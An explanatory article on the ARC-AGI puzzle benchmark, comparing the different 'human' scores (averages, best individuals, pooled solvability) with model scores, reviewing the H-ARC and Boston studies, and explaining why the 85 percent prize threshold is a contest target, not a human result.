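# Comparing AI models with people on ARC-AGI: human averages, the 85 percent threshold and misreported scores

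## How ARC-AGI tasks are scored and what a human score can mean

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. Most of the puzzles are coloured grids without words, and they require little knowledge beyond what a young child has about objects, shapes and counting. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has maintained the series and run yearly competitions on it.

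AI companies and journalists often quote a model's ARC-AGI score next to a "human" score, which has no fixed meaning. It may be the average score of ordinary participants, the score of one very good participant, or the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. Sometimes it is the 85 percent threshold that a competition set for its main prize, which isn't a human result. These numbers differ enough that the choice between them can determine whether a model counts as worse or better than people.

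### A small puzzle

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very small puzzle in which every grid is two cells by two. The solver sees three example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid. In the first pair, the input has one coloured cell, at the top left, and the output has that colour in all four cells. In the other two pairs, the coloured cell is at the bottom left, in a new colour each time, and that colour again fills the output. The solver then sees a test grid with yet another colour at the bottom right and has to work out the rule from the examples. The only correct answer is a grid with the new colour in all four cells.

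The whole puzzle is a *task*. A test grid and its correct output form a *test pair*, and some tasks have more than one. Real tasks are much harder than this one. Their grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and the hidden rule may be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to continue a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

Marking is all or nothing. The solver builds the output grid from scratch, including its height and width, and every cell has to match. A 30-by-30 answer with 899 of its 900 cells right earns zero. Some developers also track the share of correct cells, which can help with debugging but is not an ARC-AGI score. By that measure, someone who left one cell of a four-cell grid blank would get 75 percent.

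In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. This is why each ARC-AGI task has a new rule and only a handful of examples. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize described each puzzle as a test in which the solver learns a "mini skill" and then has to demonstrate it. The interview also includes a warning that success is not artificial general intelligence, since the learning stays within one narrow domain.

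Chollet's paper also discusses how to compare people with machines, in a passage that later users of the test have mostly overlooked. In his view, a fair comparison fixes a level of skill that both sides can reach and then examines which side needed less experience to get there. Comparing their top scores does not compare their intelligence. By that standard, the usual pair of percentages, one for the model and one for people, measures only what share of the puzzles each got right.

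The series now has three versions:

- **ARC-AGI-1** is the original collection from 2019. AI reasoning models have since brought it close to saturation, according to *PotARCin* (2026), meaning that little room remains at the top of the scale.
- **ARC-AGI-2** came out in March 2025 and kept the format. Its tasks are harder, often because several rules interact or because a rule changes with its context.
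- **ARC-AGI-3**, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the still grids with turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Its scores reflect how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline, so they do not mean the same as percentages on the older versions.

### Which tasks, and how many attempts

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe as follows.

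| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone | Learning the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | Unpublished, but commercial models receive them during testing | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | Nobody outside the offline competition | Competition results |

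The semi-private set is the newest, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page dates it to mid-2024. It exists because testing a model that runs on a company's own computers means sending the tasks there, which risks leaking them into later training data.

A system's score on one set of tasks does not reliably predict its score on another. Ekin Akyürek's team entered a system in 2024 that solved 62.8 percent of the public evaluation tasks and 47.5 percent of the semi-private ones. Part of such a gap can come from overfitting to tasks the developers could see, and part comes from differences in difficulty. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 has generally been easier than the private one. For the second version of the benchmark, they matched the sets to within one percentage point on human results. ARC Prize's *Official Testing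 Policy* accordingly accepts a difference of up to ten points between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1, but only three on ARC-AGI-2.

A solver may submit two answers for each test grid, and one exact match is enough. Chollet's original rule allowed three, to account for slightly ambiguous tasks and slips in filling in the grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it explained that it allows two because some tasks are ambiguous by design and a solver may need a second guess to settle which reading is right. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University still gave their participants three attempts in *H-ARC* (2024), following the 2019 paper. ARC Prize's official description of the second version, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives two attempts in one paragraph and three in another. An extra attempt can only raise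 a score, so comparing a human score from three attempts with a model's score from two slightly favors people.

When a task has several test grids, its score can depend on the scoring rule. Among the tasks that ARC Prize tried out on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68 percent had one test pair and 29 percent had two. The official criterion requires every test grid in a task to be right, but the scoring rule on the page for ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* averages over test outputs, which allows partial credit. A solver who gets exactly one grid right on each of ten two-grid tasks would score zero under the official criterion and 50 percent under the competition rule. Real results will never differ that much, because most tasks have a single test grid, but the choice of rule alone can easily change a score by a few points.

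### Three kinds of human figure

The *average individual score* is the share of tasks that one participant solves, averaged over participants or tasks. The *best individual score* is the share that the most successful participant solved. The *solvability figure* is the share of tasks that at least one person solved (at least two in some studies).

The average individual score and solvability can differ widely. Suppose ten people each try the same ten tasks, and exactly five people solve each task. There are 100 attempts and 50 successes, so the average individual score is 50 percent. Each task had at least one solver, so solvability is 100 percent. Both numbers are correct, and a headline could call either one "the human score".

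None of this determines the best individual score. It is 100 percent if the same five people solved everything and the other five solved nothing, but 50 percent if each person solved five tasks. A model that scores 60 percent on the same tasks is above the human average in both cases. It outscores half the people in the first case and everyone in the second. Working out how many people a model outperforms requires the individual scores, or at least their spread.

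Solvability also depends on how many people try. If each person has an independent 20 percent chance of solving a task, a single tester will most likely fail, but the chance that at least one of ten equally skilled testers succeeds is 89 percent. When designers drop every task that too few people solved, as ARC Prize did for the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2, a solvability of 100 percent only reflects the condition for including a task. The figure is still good evidence that the tasks are feasible. Chollet used it this way in 2019, when he reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task.

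The share of tasks solved by at least one person on a panel is a bad yardstick for a single model, because it pools the successes of many solvers. Pooling raises machine scores too. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20 percent of the private tasks, but 49 percent were solved by at least one entry. It would have been a mistake to report 49 percent as AI's score that year, and comparing one model with a panel's pooled score makes the same mistake with the human score.

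Publications mix different kinds of human score. The first two people to test the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every task, so their results give both a best individual score of 98 percent and a solvability of 100 percent. In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize published a table with two rows labelled "Human panel", one giving 100 percent for tasks that at least two people had solved and the other giving the average of 60 percent. A reader who copies only the first row will get a very different impression of how models compare with people.

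The average human score can depend on how it is calculated when people try different numbers of tasks. If one participant solves nine of ten tasks and another quits after failing two, the mean of their personal scores is 45 percent, but 75 percent of all attempts succeeded.

### How exact a score is

A test with 100 or 120 tasks gives a rough measurement. Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the statistics in a paper on model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that might have been on it. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. When each task earns either 1 or 0, the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

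SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 85 percent on 100 tasks it comes to about 3.6 percentage points. For 53 percent on 120 tasks it is about 4.6. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent interval, which runs from roughly 78 to 92 percent in the first case and from 44 to 62 in the second.

Small leads between models therefore deserve little weight. If their results were independent, two models scoring near 53 percent on 120 tasks would need to be almost 13 points apart before the interval for their difference excluded zero. The results are rarely independent, because both models faced the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so Miller recommends comparing them task by task. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, this comparison reduces the required gap to about 9 points. Counting test grids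 as separate tasks would understate the error, because two grids in one task share a rule.

A model's answers also vary by chance, and *evalci* (2026) points out that its score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. ARC Prize runs each official evaluation only once.

The formula describes how the average could change with other tasks, but a human average also depends on who took part, and more so the more people vary. In the invented example, if five people solved every task and five solved none, the average of 50 percent would have a standard error of about 17 points from the choice of people alone, because another group of ten could easily include seven strong solvers. If all ten people solved exactly five tasks each, the data would show no sign of such variation.

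More participants reduce this error, but they don't correct a biased sample, such as one made up of volunteers who like puzzles. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists small or convenient samples and missing error estimates among the common faults of human baselines, and concludes that claims of "human-level" performance depend on who took the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system. The 2019 sample of three people with high IQs falls far short of this standard.

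### Reading a quoted score

To interpret an ARC-AGI percentage in the news, a reader needs to know the version, the set and the number of attempts. The reader also needs more than the model's name, because ARC Prize often tests one model at several reasoning levels, and the results can be far apart. These levels differ in how much computation the model uses before it answers. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off by default, but a company may turn them on in its own tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it also matters which *harness* the testers used, meaning the software that controls what the model sees and remembers during a game.

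A score depends on coverage, the share of test tasks for which the model returned an answer. Long reasoning runs sometimes end without one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 tasks and gets 60 right. Its score is 60 percent if missing answers count as wrong, as they do on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, and 75 percent if the tester leaves those tasks out. The leaderboard labels some results "preview", which means they are unofficial and may be based on incomplete testing.

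The reader first needs to know which of the three kinds of human score is being reported. The reader also needs the details that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends developers give for any human baseline, such as how many people took part, how the study recruited and paid them, how uncertain the result is, and how their test differed from the model's.

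## What people score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1

Human averages in the main studies of ARC-AGI-1 range from 47.8 to 89.5 percent, mostly because of differences in who took the test, which tasks they got and how many answers they could submit. The human average most comparable to an official model score is 60.2 percent, from online workers who had two attempts at the public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize ranks commercial models on a different set of tasks, though, so even this comparison is inexact.

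### Estimates before 2024

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 without a human score. He wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a typical person can solve most of the evaluation set without training, and that people appeared to solve the majority of tasks on their first try. He gave no percentage, so "most" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent, and the only human test he described involved three high-IQ people. He hoped to collect a statistically useful amount of human data later and use people's success rates to estimate how hard each task was.

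Johnson, Vong and colleagues at New York University published the first measurements in *Fast and flexible* (2021). They tested 95 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The workers solved 83.8 percent of their tasks within three attempts, just under the 85 percent that ARC Prize later required for its grand prize. Each worker got ten tasks from a pool of 40, so roughly 23 people tried each task. They drew their answers in an editor modelled on Chollet's own, and after each submission they learned only whether it was right. The most common score was ten out of ten, but only 38.1 percent of the workers who tried the hardest task solved it.

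All 40 tasks came from the training set, the easier of the two public sets. Johnson's team also chose only tasks with a single test grid and an output no larger than 15 by 15 cells. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 57.5 percent of these 40 tasks but only 21 percent of the competition's hidden ones. Part of that drop arose because competitors could study the training tasks while writing their programs, not because the hidden tasks were harder. Still, the human score of 83.8 percent should be compared with 57.5 percent, as Johnson and colleagues did. Comparing it with 21 percent would more than double the human lead.

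The often-repeated scores of 97 and 98 percent come from the two people who first tried the private evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues reported the scores in one sentence of their paper on the 2024 competition. They did not explain how they found the testers, how much time the testers had or how many attempts the testers could make. The foundation repeated the scores in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) without adding any detail.

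Two people's results are enough to show that scores in the high nineties are possible, but not how common they are. The pair solved all 100 tasks between them, with one person missing three and the other missing two. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the misses had fallen at random, there would have been a 94 percent chance that no task was missed by both.

### The H-ARC study

The largest study by far is *H-ARC*, which LeGris and colleagues published in 2024. They tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on all 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with 783 people on the training tasks and 946 on the evaluation tasks. Each worker normally got five random tasks from one of the two sets. The first 241 people in the training group got ten, but the researchers then halved the number to discourage people from quitting. On average, 11.8 people took each training task and 10.3 took each evaluation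 task. The training data build on data from the 2021 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Before starting, each worker watched an animated tutorial, solved a practice task and answered questions about the instructions. Individual tasks had no time limit. After the first submission, but before learning whether it was right, the worker had to describe the rule in words. The job paid $10, plus $1 if the worker had solved one randomly chosen task and described it adequately.

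With three attempts, the workers averaged 76.2 percent on the training tasks and 64.2 percent on the evaluation tasks. The table gives the average percentages for each number of attempts.

| Attempts | Training average | Evaluation average | Evaluation average, allowing for dropout | Evaluation tasks solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9 | 47.8 | 41.6 to 54.6 | 95.8 |
| Two | 72.6 | 60.2 | 52.4 to 65.4 | 97.8 |
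| Three | 76.2 | 64.2 | 55.9 to 68.9 | 98.8 |

The researchers scored only the first test grid of each task, but the official criterion requires solving all of them, so their method slightly favors people. They counted only 19 test pairs in the evaluation set that belong to tasks with more than one, so this affects at most about one task in twenty. If a fifth of the people who solved the first grid of those tasks had failed the second, the two-attempt average would fall by about half a percentage point.

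Many workers were much better or much worse at these puzzles than the averages suggest. If everyone had had the same 64.2 percent chance of solving each evaluation task, about 11 percent would have solved all five and fewer than 1 percent would have solved none. In fact, 33.8 percent solved every task they tried and 16.7 percent solved none. People who quit after a task or two enlarge both groups, but there were too few of them to account for the difference. Five tasks per person are too few to rank individuals, so the study cannot show what share of people a model scoring 70 percent would beat.

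A revised version appeared in the journal *Scientific Data* in 2025. Its abstract gives no averages and presents the work mainly as a dataset of people's answers, editing steps and written descriptions. The project's website now subtitles *H-ARC* "A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset", whereas the 2024 subtitle was about a robust estimate of human performance. Other researchers still cite the 2024 averages.

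### Matching the number of attempts

ARC Prize allows a model two answers per test grid, so the comparable human average for an official score is 60.2 percent. The better-known 64.2 percent includes a third attempt. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, because the stronger of the two AI systems in the study reached only 42 percent with two attempts. But a model that scores 62 percent is ahead of the average worker when both get two attempts and behind when the worker gets a third.

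Even with the same number of attempts, people and competition entries are tested under different conditions. A worker making a second attempt already knew that the first answer was wrong, while a competition entry submits both answers together, without feedback. The editor in *H-ARC* also blocked workers from submitting the same answer twice for a task. The researchers added that rule partway through the training phase, and before then about 8 percent of wrong second and third submissions were repeats.

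A second attempt raised people's evaluation score from 47.8 to 60.2 percent, an increase of about a quarter. The stronger AI system improved by about a tenth, from 38.5 to 42 percent. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better at learning from minimal feedback. They may well be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because only the people received feedback between attempts. None of these studies measured people who had to commit to two answers in advance, but their average would probably lie between 47.8 and 60.2 percent.

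Chollet remarked in 2019 that people seem to solve the majority of tasks on their first try. The workers' one-attempt scores fit this on the training set, at 59.9 percent, but not on the evaluation set, where they were just under 50 percent.

### The workers who quit

Of the 946 people who started on evaluation tasks, 242 quit before finishing, most without giving a reason. This left 13.3 percent of the expected results missing. If people tended to quit because they found the puzzles too hard, the average of the remaining results is too high.

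LeGris and colleagues estimated limits on the possible error by making up results for the tasks that workers who quit had not completed. For a worker who had completed two tasks, they drew three more at random and counted all three as failures. They did this for everyone who had quit, repeated the process 1,000 times and averaged the outcomes, which gave 55.9 percent for three attempts. Counting the missing tasks as successes gave 68.9 percent.

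A short calculation comes close to both numbers. If *p* is the average of the observed results and *m* is the share of results that are missing, then

lowest average = (1 − m) × p

highest average = (1 − m) × p + m

With *p* = 0.642 and *m* = 0.133, these come to 55.7 and 69.0 percent. They differ by *m*, so a study with more dropout has a wider range regardless of how many people it tests. For two attempts, the published range is 52.4 to 65.4 percent.

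The authors consider both ends somewhat unrealistic. A worker whose browser froze would have solved some of the remaining tasks, and nobody would expect a worker who gave up in frustration to solve all of them. The lower half of the range nevertheless looks more plausible than the upper half. About 26 percent of workers failed to finish on the evaluation tasks, against 11 percent on the easier training tasks, which is the pattern one would expect if difficulty drove people away. (The two groups took part in separate phases of the study, so difficulty may not be the only reason.)

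This range is not a confidence interval and does not include sampling error, which is fairly small here. The two-attempt success rates of the 400 evaluation tasks had a standard deviation of 23.3 points, so their average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Dropout is a much larger source of uncertainty.

### Nearly every task had a solver

In *H-ARC*, at least one person solved 790 of the 800 tasks (98.8 percent) within three attempts. The ten unsolved tasks included five from each set. Only 22 evaluation tasks were solved by everyone who tried them.

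The difference between 98.8 and 64.2 percent is the largest source of confusion about human performance on ARC-AGI-1, and the original paper's main results table adds to it by giving each human score as a pair, "avg / best". "Best" means the share of tasks that at least one person solved, but a reader could easily take it to mean the score of the most successful participant. No worker could have scored 98.8 percent on the whole set, because each saw only a handful of tasks.

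LeGris and colleagues use these figures to assess both performance, which is how workers typically do under particular conditions, and competence, which is whether a person can solve the task at all. They expect evidence of competence to last longer because it depends less on pay or mood. On more than 90 percent of the tasks, at least three of the ten or so people who tried succeeded, which is evidence of competence. The participants were ordinary online workers, not AI researchers, so people outside the designer's circle can solve the puzzles.

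They also propose the pooled score as a challenging goal for AI, as expert play once was in chess and Go. The analogy is weak because a chess champion is a single player, while the pooled score combines the results of many people.

Researchers have also used the pooled figure in place of the average. In their paper on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI tasks as "easy for humans" and cited the New York study's finding that at least one worker had solved 99 percent of the public evaluation tasks. They did not mention that, in the same data, workers given two attempts failed about four in ten evaluation tasks on average. One success among ten people shows that a person can solve a task, but not that the task is easy.

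### Pay, motivation and who takes part

A common objection to the 60 percent average is that online workers don't try very hard. *H-ARC* gave them little financial reason to. It paid them $10 regardless of their results, plus a $1 bonus that depended on one task out of five, so solving another task was worth about 20 cents on average. LeGris and colleagues accept the point. They write that their average reflects how "a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at that rate of pay, and other conditions could have given a different number.

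The best evidence on how much conditions matter comes from a Boston University study, *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two groups the same 75 training tasks, with three attempts per task. The first group was 40 people from a university job board, who each earned $30 and worked while an experimenter supervised them by video call. They averaged 89.5 percent. The second group was Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $5 plus 10 to 20 cents for each task they solved. The 220 whose results the researchers analyzed averaged 80.1 percent.

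So the two groups' averages differed by more than nine points on the same tasks. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Ahn's team recruited 233 online workers and kept only those who had solved more than ten tasks. But we can't attribute the gap to pay, because the groups differed in other ways. The job-board group also had an experimenter watching, probably included many students, and saw the examples and the editor on one screen, while the online workers switched between two views. None of the New York or Boston studies varied pay while holding the other conditions fixed.

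It is also unclear whether online workers score below the general public. About 61 percent of the 220 workers in the Boston study had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was older than 35. The workers in H-ARC ranged from 18 to 77, and LeGris's team recruited them through CloudResearch, which screens Mechanical Turk users for careless work. A representative sample of adults might do better because more of them would care about the result, or worse because more of them would be unused to this kind of puzzle. Without such a sample, the 60.2 percent figure can only be said to describe online workers. Supervised recruits from a university would probably score higher on the same tasks.

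The evidence is fairly clear that people do not need more than five tasks to get the hang of the test. The online workers in the Boston study took their tasks in random order, and most completed at least 70. As they went on, they started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. Fatigue may have hidden some learning, but Ahn and colleagues found no sign that practice on earlier tasks helped with later ones. This fits what Chollet wrote in 2019, that he did not expect people to improve by practising on the training set.

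### The cost of drawing the answer

A person has to fill in the output grid by hand, usually in an editor they have never used, while a language model writes it out as text. Some human failures are therefore misclicks, and a comparison of reasoning ability should exclude them.

Drawing takes up much of the time. In the 2021 study, workers needed 3 minutes and 6 seconds per task on average but made their first move after 36 seconds. In *H-ARC*, the time per attempt was 4 minutes and 19 seconds on training tasks and 6 minutes and 39 seconds on evaluation tasks. When the researchers counted only pauses of more than five seconds on the way to a correct answer, and subtracted the time spent writing descriptions, the times fell to about 1 minute on training tasks and 1.6 minutes on evaluation tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize puts the average at about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 task. That is close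 to the time workers in the 2021 study took to make their first move, and far less than they took to finish.

If slips in drawing caused most failures, people should fail more often on tasks that need more drawing. The studies hardly show this:

- On the evaluation tasks in H-ARC, the size of the output grid had practically no correlation with the success rate (r = −0.02). On the training tasks the correlation was weak (r = −0.16).
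- Among the online workers in the Boston study, a task's difficulty was unrelated to the size of its grid and had no significant relation to the number of edits the answer required. It rose strongly with the time people spent looking at the examples before they began to draw (r = 0.69).

People mostly fail, then, because they haven't found the rule. These correlations cannot rule out a small loss that is the same on every task, such as a few percent of answers with one wrong cell. They are also little help in judging how well people choose the grid's size. The editor in H-ARC started with an empty three-by-three grid, and 26.5 percent of people's wrong answers on the evaluation tasks had the wrong height or width, compared with 8 to 10 percent of the wrong answers from the two AI systems. Some of those workers may have misread the rule, and others may have forgotten to resize the grid. The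 Boston researchers avoided the problem by choosing only tasks in which the input and output have the same size, which is another reason their averages are higher.

People who notice a slip can correct it on a second attempt. Slips made in the editor are therefore a stronger reason to doubt the one-attempt average of 47.8 percent than the two-attempt average of 60.2 percent.

### Sets of unequal difficulty

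The 12-point gap between the training and evaluation sets in *H-ARC* is far too large to be chance, so the averages of 83.8, 76.2 and 80.1 percent, which all come from training tasks, should not appear next to a model's evaluation score. The researchers could not fully explain why the evaluation tasks are harder. They suspect that the rules are longer or use operations that people find hard to recognize, such as laying two parts of a grid on top of each other and combining them by a logical rule. Larger grids are not the reason, since evaluation tasks were often harder even when the grids were the same size.

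No human average appears to exist for the semi-private set, on which ARC Prize ranks commercial models. The New York researchers tested people on public tasks only, and ARC Prize says it selected the semi-private tasks by hand but gives no human result for them. The two testers who scored 97 and 98 percent worked on the original private tasks. They may have seen some of the semi-private tasks too, because Chollet counted 200 private tasks in 2019 and ARC Prize now lists 100 private and 100 semi-private, but ARC Prize has not confirmed that the semi-private tasks came from the original 200.

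The human average on the public evaluation set is therefore only a substitute for an average on the semi-private set, and it is probably too high. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on the 2024 competition that the evaluation sets did not seem equally hard for people, though they called the evidence anecdotal. They also list seven AI systems with results on both sets. Six did worse on the semi-private tasks, and the average drop across all seven was about five points. Overfitting may account for some of that drop. If the rest reflects harder puzzles, people would also score below 60.2 percent on the semi-private set.

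How much this matters depends on the model. *PotARCin* describes today's reasoning models as having nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. Models at that level are so far above the online workers' average that a few points either way can't change the order. Even OpenAI's o3-preview, which scored 75 percent in December 2024, was almost ten points above the most optimistic two-attempt estimate. But if a model scores 55 or 60 percent on the semi-private set, nobody can currently say whether it is above or below the average person on the same test.

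## The 85 percent prize threshold

In June 2024, ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team whose program could solve 85 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. This threshold was a contest target and did not come from a study of people. It was easy to mistake for a typical person's score because it was close to the best-known human average at the time, and ARC Prize sometimes described it in terms of human performance.

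### The conditions behind the score

Winning the money required more than a high score. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. According to Chollet and colleagues, each 2024 entry had twelve hours to work through 100 private tasks on a single graphics processor (GPU). Entries had no internet connection, which excluded every model that runs on a company's own servers. Winners also had to publish their code. ARC Prize valued the computing at about $10 per entry. It allowed up to $10,000 on a separate leaderboard for online models, which carried no grand prize.

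The limit on computing matters because a program that searches for answers can usually score higher by searching longer, so without a limit, a team with enough money could have won the prize by spending more. Chollet's team concluded that a score reflects both a method and its computing budget. One entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs for each task. Chollet's team estimated that the same approach would reach 85 percent with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars.

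The publication rule decided who won in 2024. A team called MindsAI had the best private score, 55.5 percent, but won no prize because it did not publish its method. First prize went to a team called the ARChitects, with 53.5 percent. This seems to have surprised forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, who answered the question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024). In their final forecast, they gave a 94 percent chance that the winner would score at least 55 but less than 70 percent, probably because they expected MindsAI to win. They gave a score of 85 percent or more a 1 percent chance.

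ARC Prize closed this gap the next year. The rules for *ARC Prize 2025* required teams to publish their solutions before they learned their final private scores. During the contest, teams saw only their semi-private scores, and ARC Prize ran the private evaluation once, after the deadline. This makes it harder to tune a program to the test by submitting it repeatedly.

Entries since 2025 have had four newer GPUs, and ARC Prize valued that computing at about $50. A run must cover 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private, so the budget is about 21 cents per task. The 2025 rules also mentioned a limit of roughly $2.50 per task, but the hardware limit was far stricter.

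*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on preparing open models for the contest, calculates that a model with 27 billion parameters can write about 21 million tokens (word fragments) in twelve hours on these GPUs, or 62,000 for each test grid. That is enough for one long attempt at every grid, but not for a second of the same length, although the rules allow two answers.

### Why 85

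ARC Prize explained on its website that it chose 85 percent because the score was "high enough to consider ARC-AGI as solved" but low enough to allow for flaws in the test. The explanation, which Melanie Mitchell (2024) quoted in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, doesn't mention people.

A threshold of 85 percent on 100 tasks allows 15 failures. It seems unlikely that 15 of the private tasks were faulty, since the first two people to try them solved all 100 between them. The margin looks like a round number chosen for safety.

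Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long followed the benchmark, wasn't sure why the organisers had picked 85 percent, but thought it was related to the 84 percent average from the 2021 New York study. This is plausible, because that study supplied the only measured human average when the contest opened. Mitchell knew of no test of people on the harder evaluation tasks, and suspected that 84 percent was too high for those tasks. *H-ARC* soon confirmed this, reporting an average of 60.2 percent with two attempts.

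### The case for reading it as human level

The best evidence for reading the 85 percent threshold as a human score comes from ARC Prize itself. In June 2024 it advertised the contest with the words "Humans easily score 85% in ARC" and contrasted this with 34 percent for the best AI systems. Good Judgment Open quoted the claim about humans in its question.

Its president, Greg Kamradt, made a similar comparison on 20 December 2024, in OpenAI's broadcast announcing its o3 model. He reported that o3 had scored 87.5 percent on the semi-private tasks using a large amount of computing. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he said this was especially important because human performance is "comparable at 85% threshold", and called passing that level "a major milestone". A viewer who knew nothing else about the test would naturally conclude that people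 score about 85 percent.

Within minutes, Willison (2024) summarized Kamradt's remark in *Live blog* as a claim that a model had beaten "the top result for a human" for the first time. Kamradt had not said this, and it was wrong, because the two people who tested the private tasks had scored 97 and 98 percent.

Read charitably, the advertisement's claim that "Humans easily score 85%" could mean that a capable person who makes an effort can reach that score, as the two testers did. The supervised recruits in the Boston study averaged 89.5 percent, although they had three attempts at easier tasks. So 85 percent is a reasonable guess at what a careful adult scores on the training set. But the contest used harder tasks, and most readers look to a "human score" to learn how ordinary people do.

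### Checking the mark against human results

The 85 percent threshold lies well above the score of a typical online worker but below that of a very good solver. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, it is about 25 points above the average worker's score and almost 20 points above the most generous estimate that allows for dropout. The two private-set testers each scored at least 12 points above the threshold.

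Nobody knows what share of people would reach 85 percent. A third of the workers in *H-ARC* had perfect scores, but they each attempted too few tasks for us to estimate that share from their scores. Someone who solves 85 percent of such tasks in the long run would get five out of five only 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), and many weaker solvers would sometimes get five out of five too.

ARC Prize kept the threshold at 85 percent for ARC-AGI-2, which is stronger evidence against reading it as a measure of human performance. On that test, ARC Prize reported an average of 60 percent for individuals and 100 percent for its human panel. The threshold would have dropped to about 60 percent if it were meant to represent the average person, or risen to 100 percent if it were meant to represent everything people can solve.

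ARC Prize had already settled on the number. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published on the day of the broadcast and three months before ARC-AGI-2 came out, the foundation promised to continue the contest until someone produced a "high-efficiency, open-source solution scoring 85%". The same post described o3, which had scored 87.5 percent, as "arguably approaching human-level performance". "Approaching" would have been an odd word to choose if the foundation had considered 85 percent to be the human level.

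Treating 85 percent as the human score makes people look better at these puzzles than they are, and it makes AI look further behind. At the end of 2024, the best offline program was almost 30 points short of the prize threshold but less than 5 points below the online workers' average. The comparison with workers is rough, because they did public tasks and the program did private ones. But the private tasks were generally harder, so the average worker might have scored even closer to the program on them.

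### The competitions from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Private test | Computing per entry | Reward for reaching 85 percent | Best private score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, 100 tasks | One GPU, 12 hours | $600,000 grand prize | 55.5 percent (prize winner: 53.5) |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, 120 tasks | Four GPUs, 12 hours | $700,000 grand prize | 24.0 percent |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, 120 tasks | Four GPUs, 12 hours | $150,000 bonus | 91.25 percent |

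Scores fell in 2025 because the test was harder. NVARC won with 24.0 percent, and *ARC Prize 2025* puts its cost at 20 cents per task. The ARChitects, who had won the year before with 53.5 percent, came second with 16.5 percent, and MindsAI came third with 12.6 percent. Again, no team won the grand prize.

In 2026, ARC Prize changed the reward for scoring 85 percent. In an early version of the rules, from March, it planned to give the top prize of $425,000 to the best score, whether or not it reached 85 percent, and to add a $200,000 bonus for reaching it, because this would be the last official Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-2. In a later version, ARC Prize reserved a $275,000 grand prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and cut the bonus for 85 percent to $150,000. Under either version, a team could win the largest prize without reaching 85 percent. The other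 conditions remained, including the ban on internet access and the requirement that teams publish their solutions before receiving private scores.

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in the article *ARC Prize 2026* on the technology site Paktechstan, reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent, and Tufa Labs came second. The four teams shared the $150,000 bonus, although the rules had promised it to the first eligible solution.

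News reports have confused the prizes. Faisal writes that a score of 85 percent unlocks the grand prize, which was true in 2024 and 2025 but not under the 2026 rules. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize after scoring 91.25 percent. If the later rules applied as written, Chen won that prize for the written account, and the first-place award and a share of the bonus for the score.

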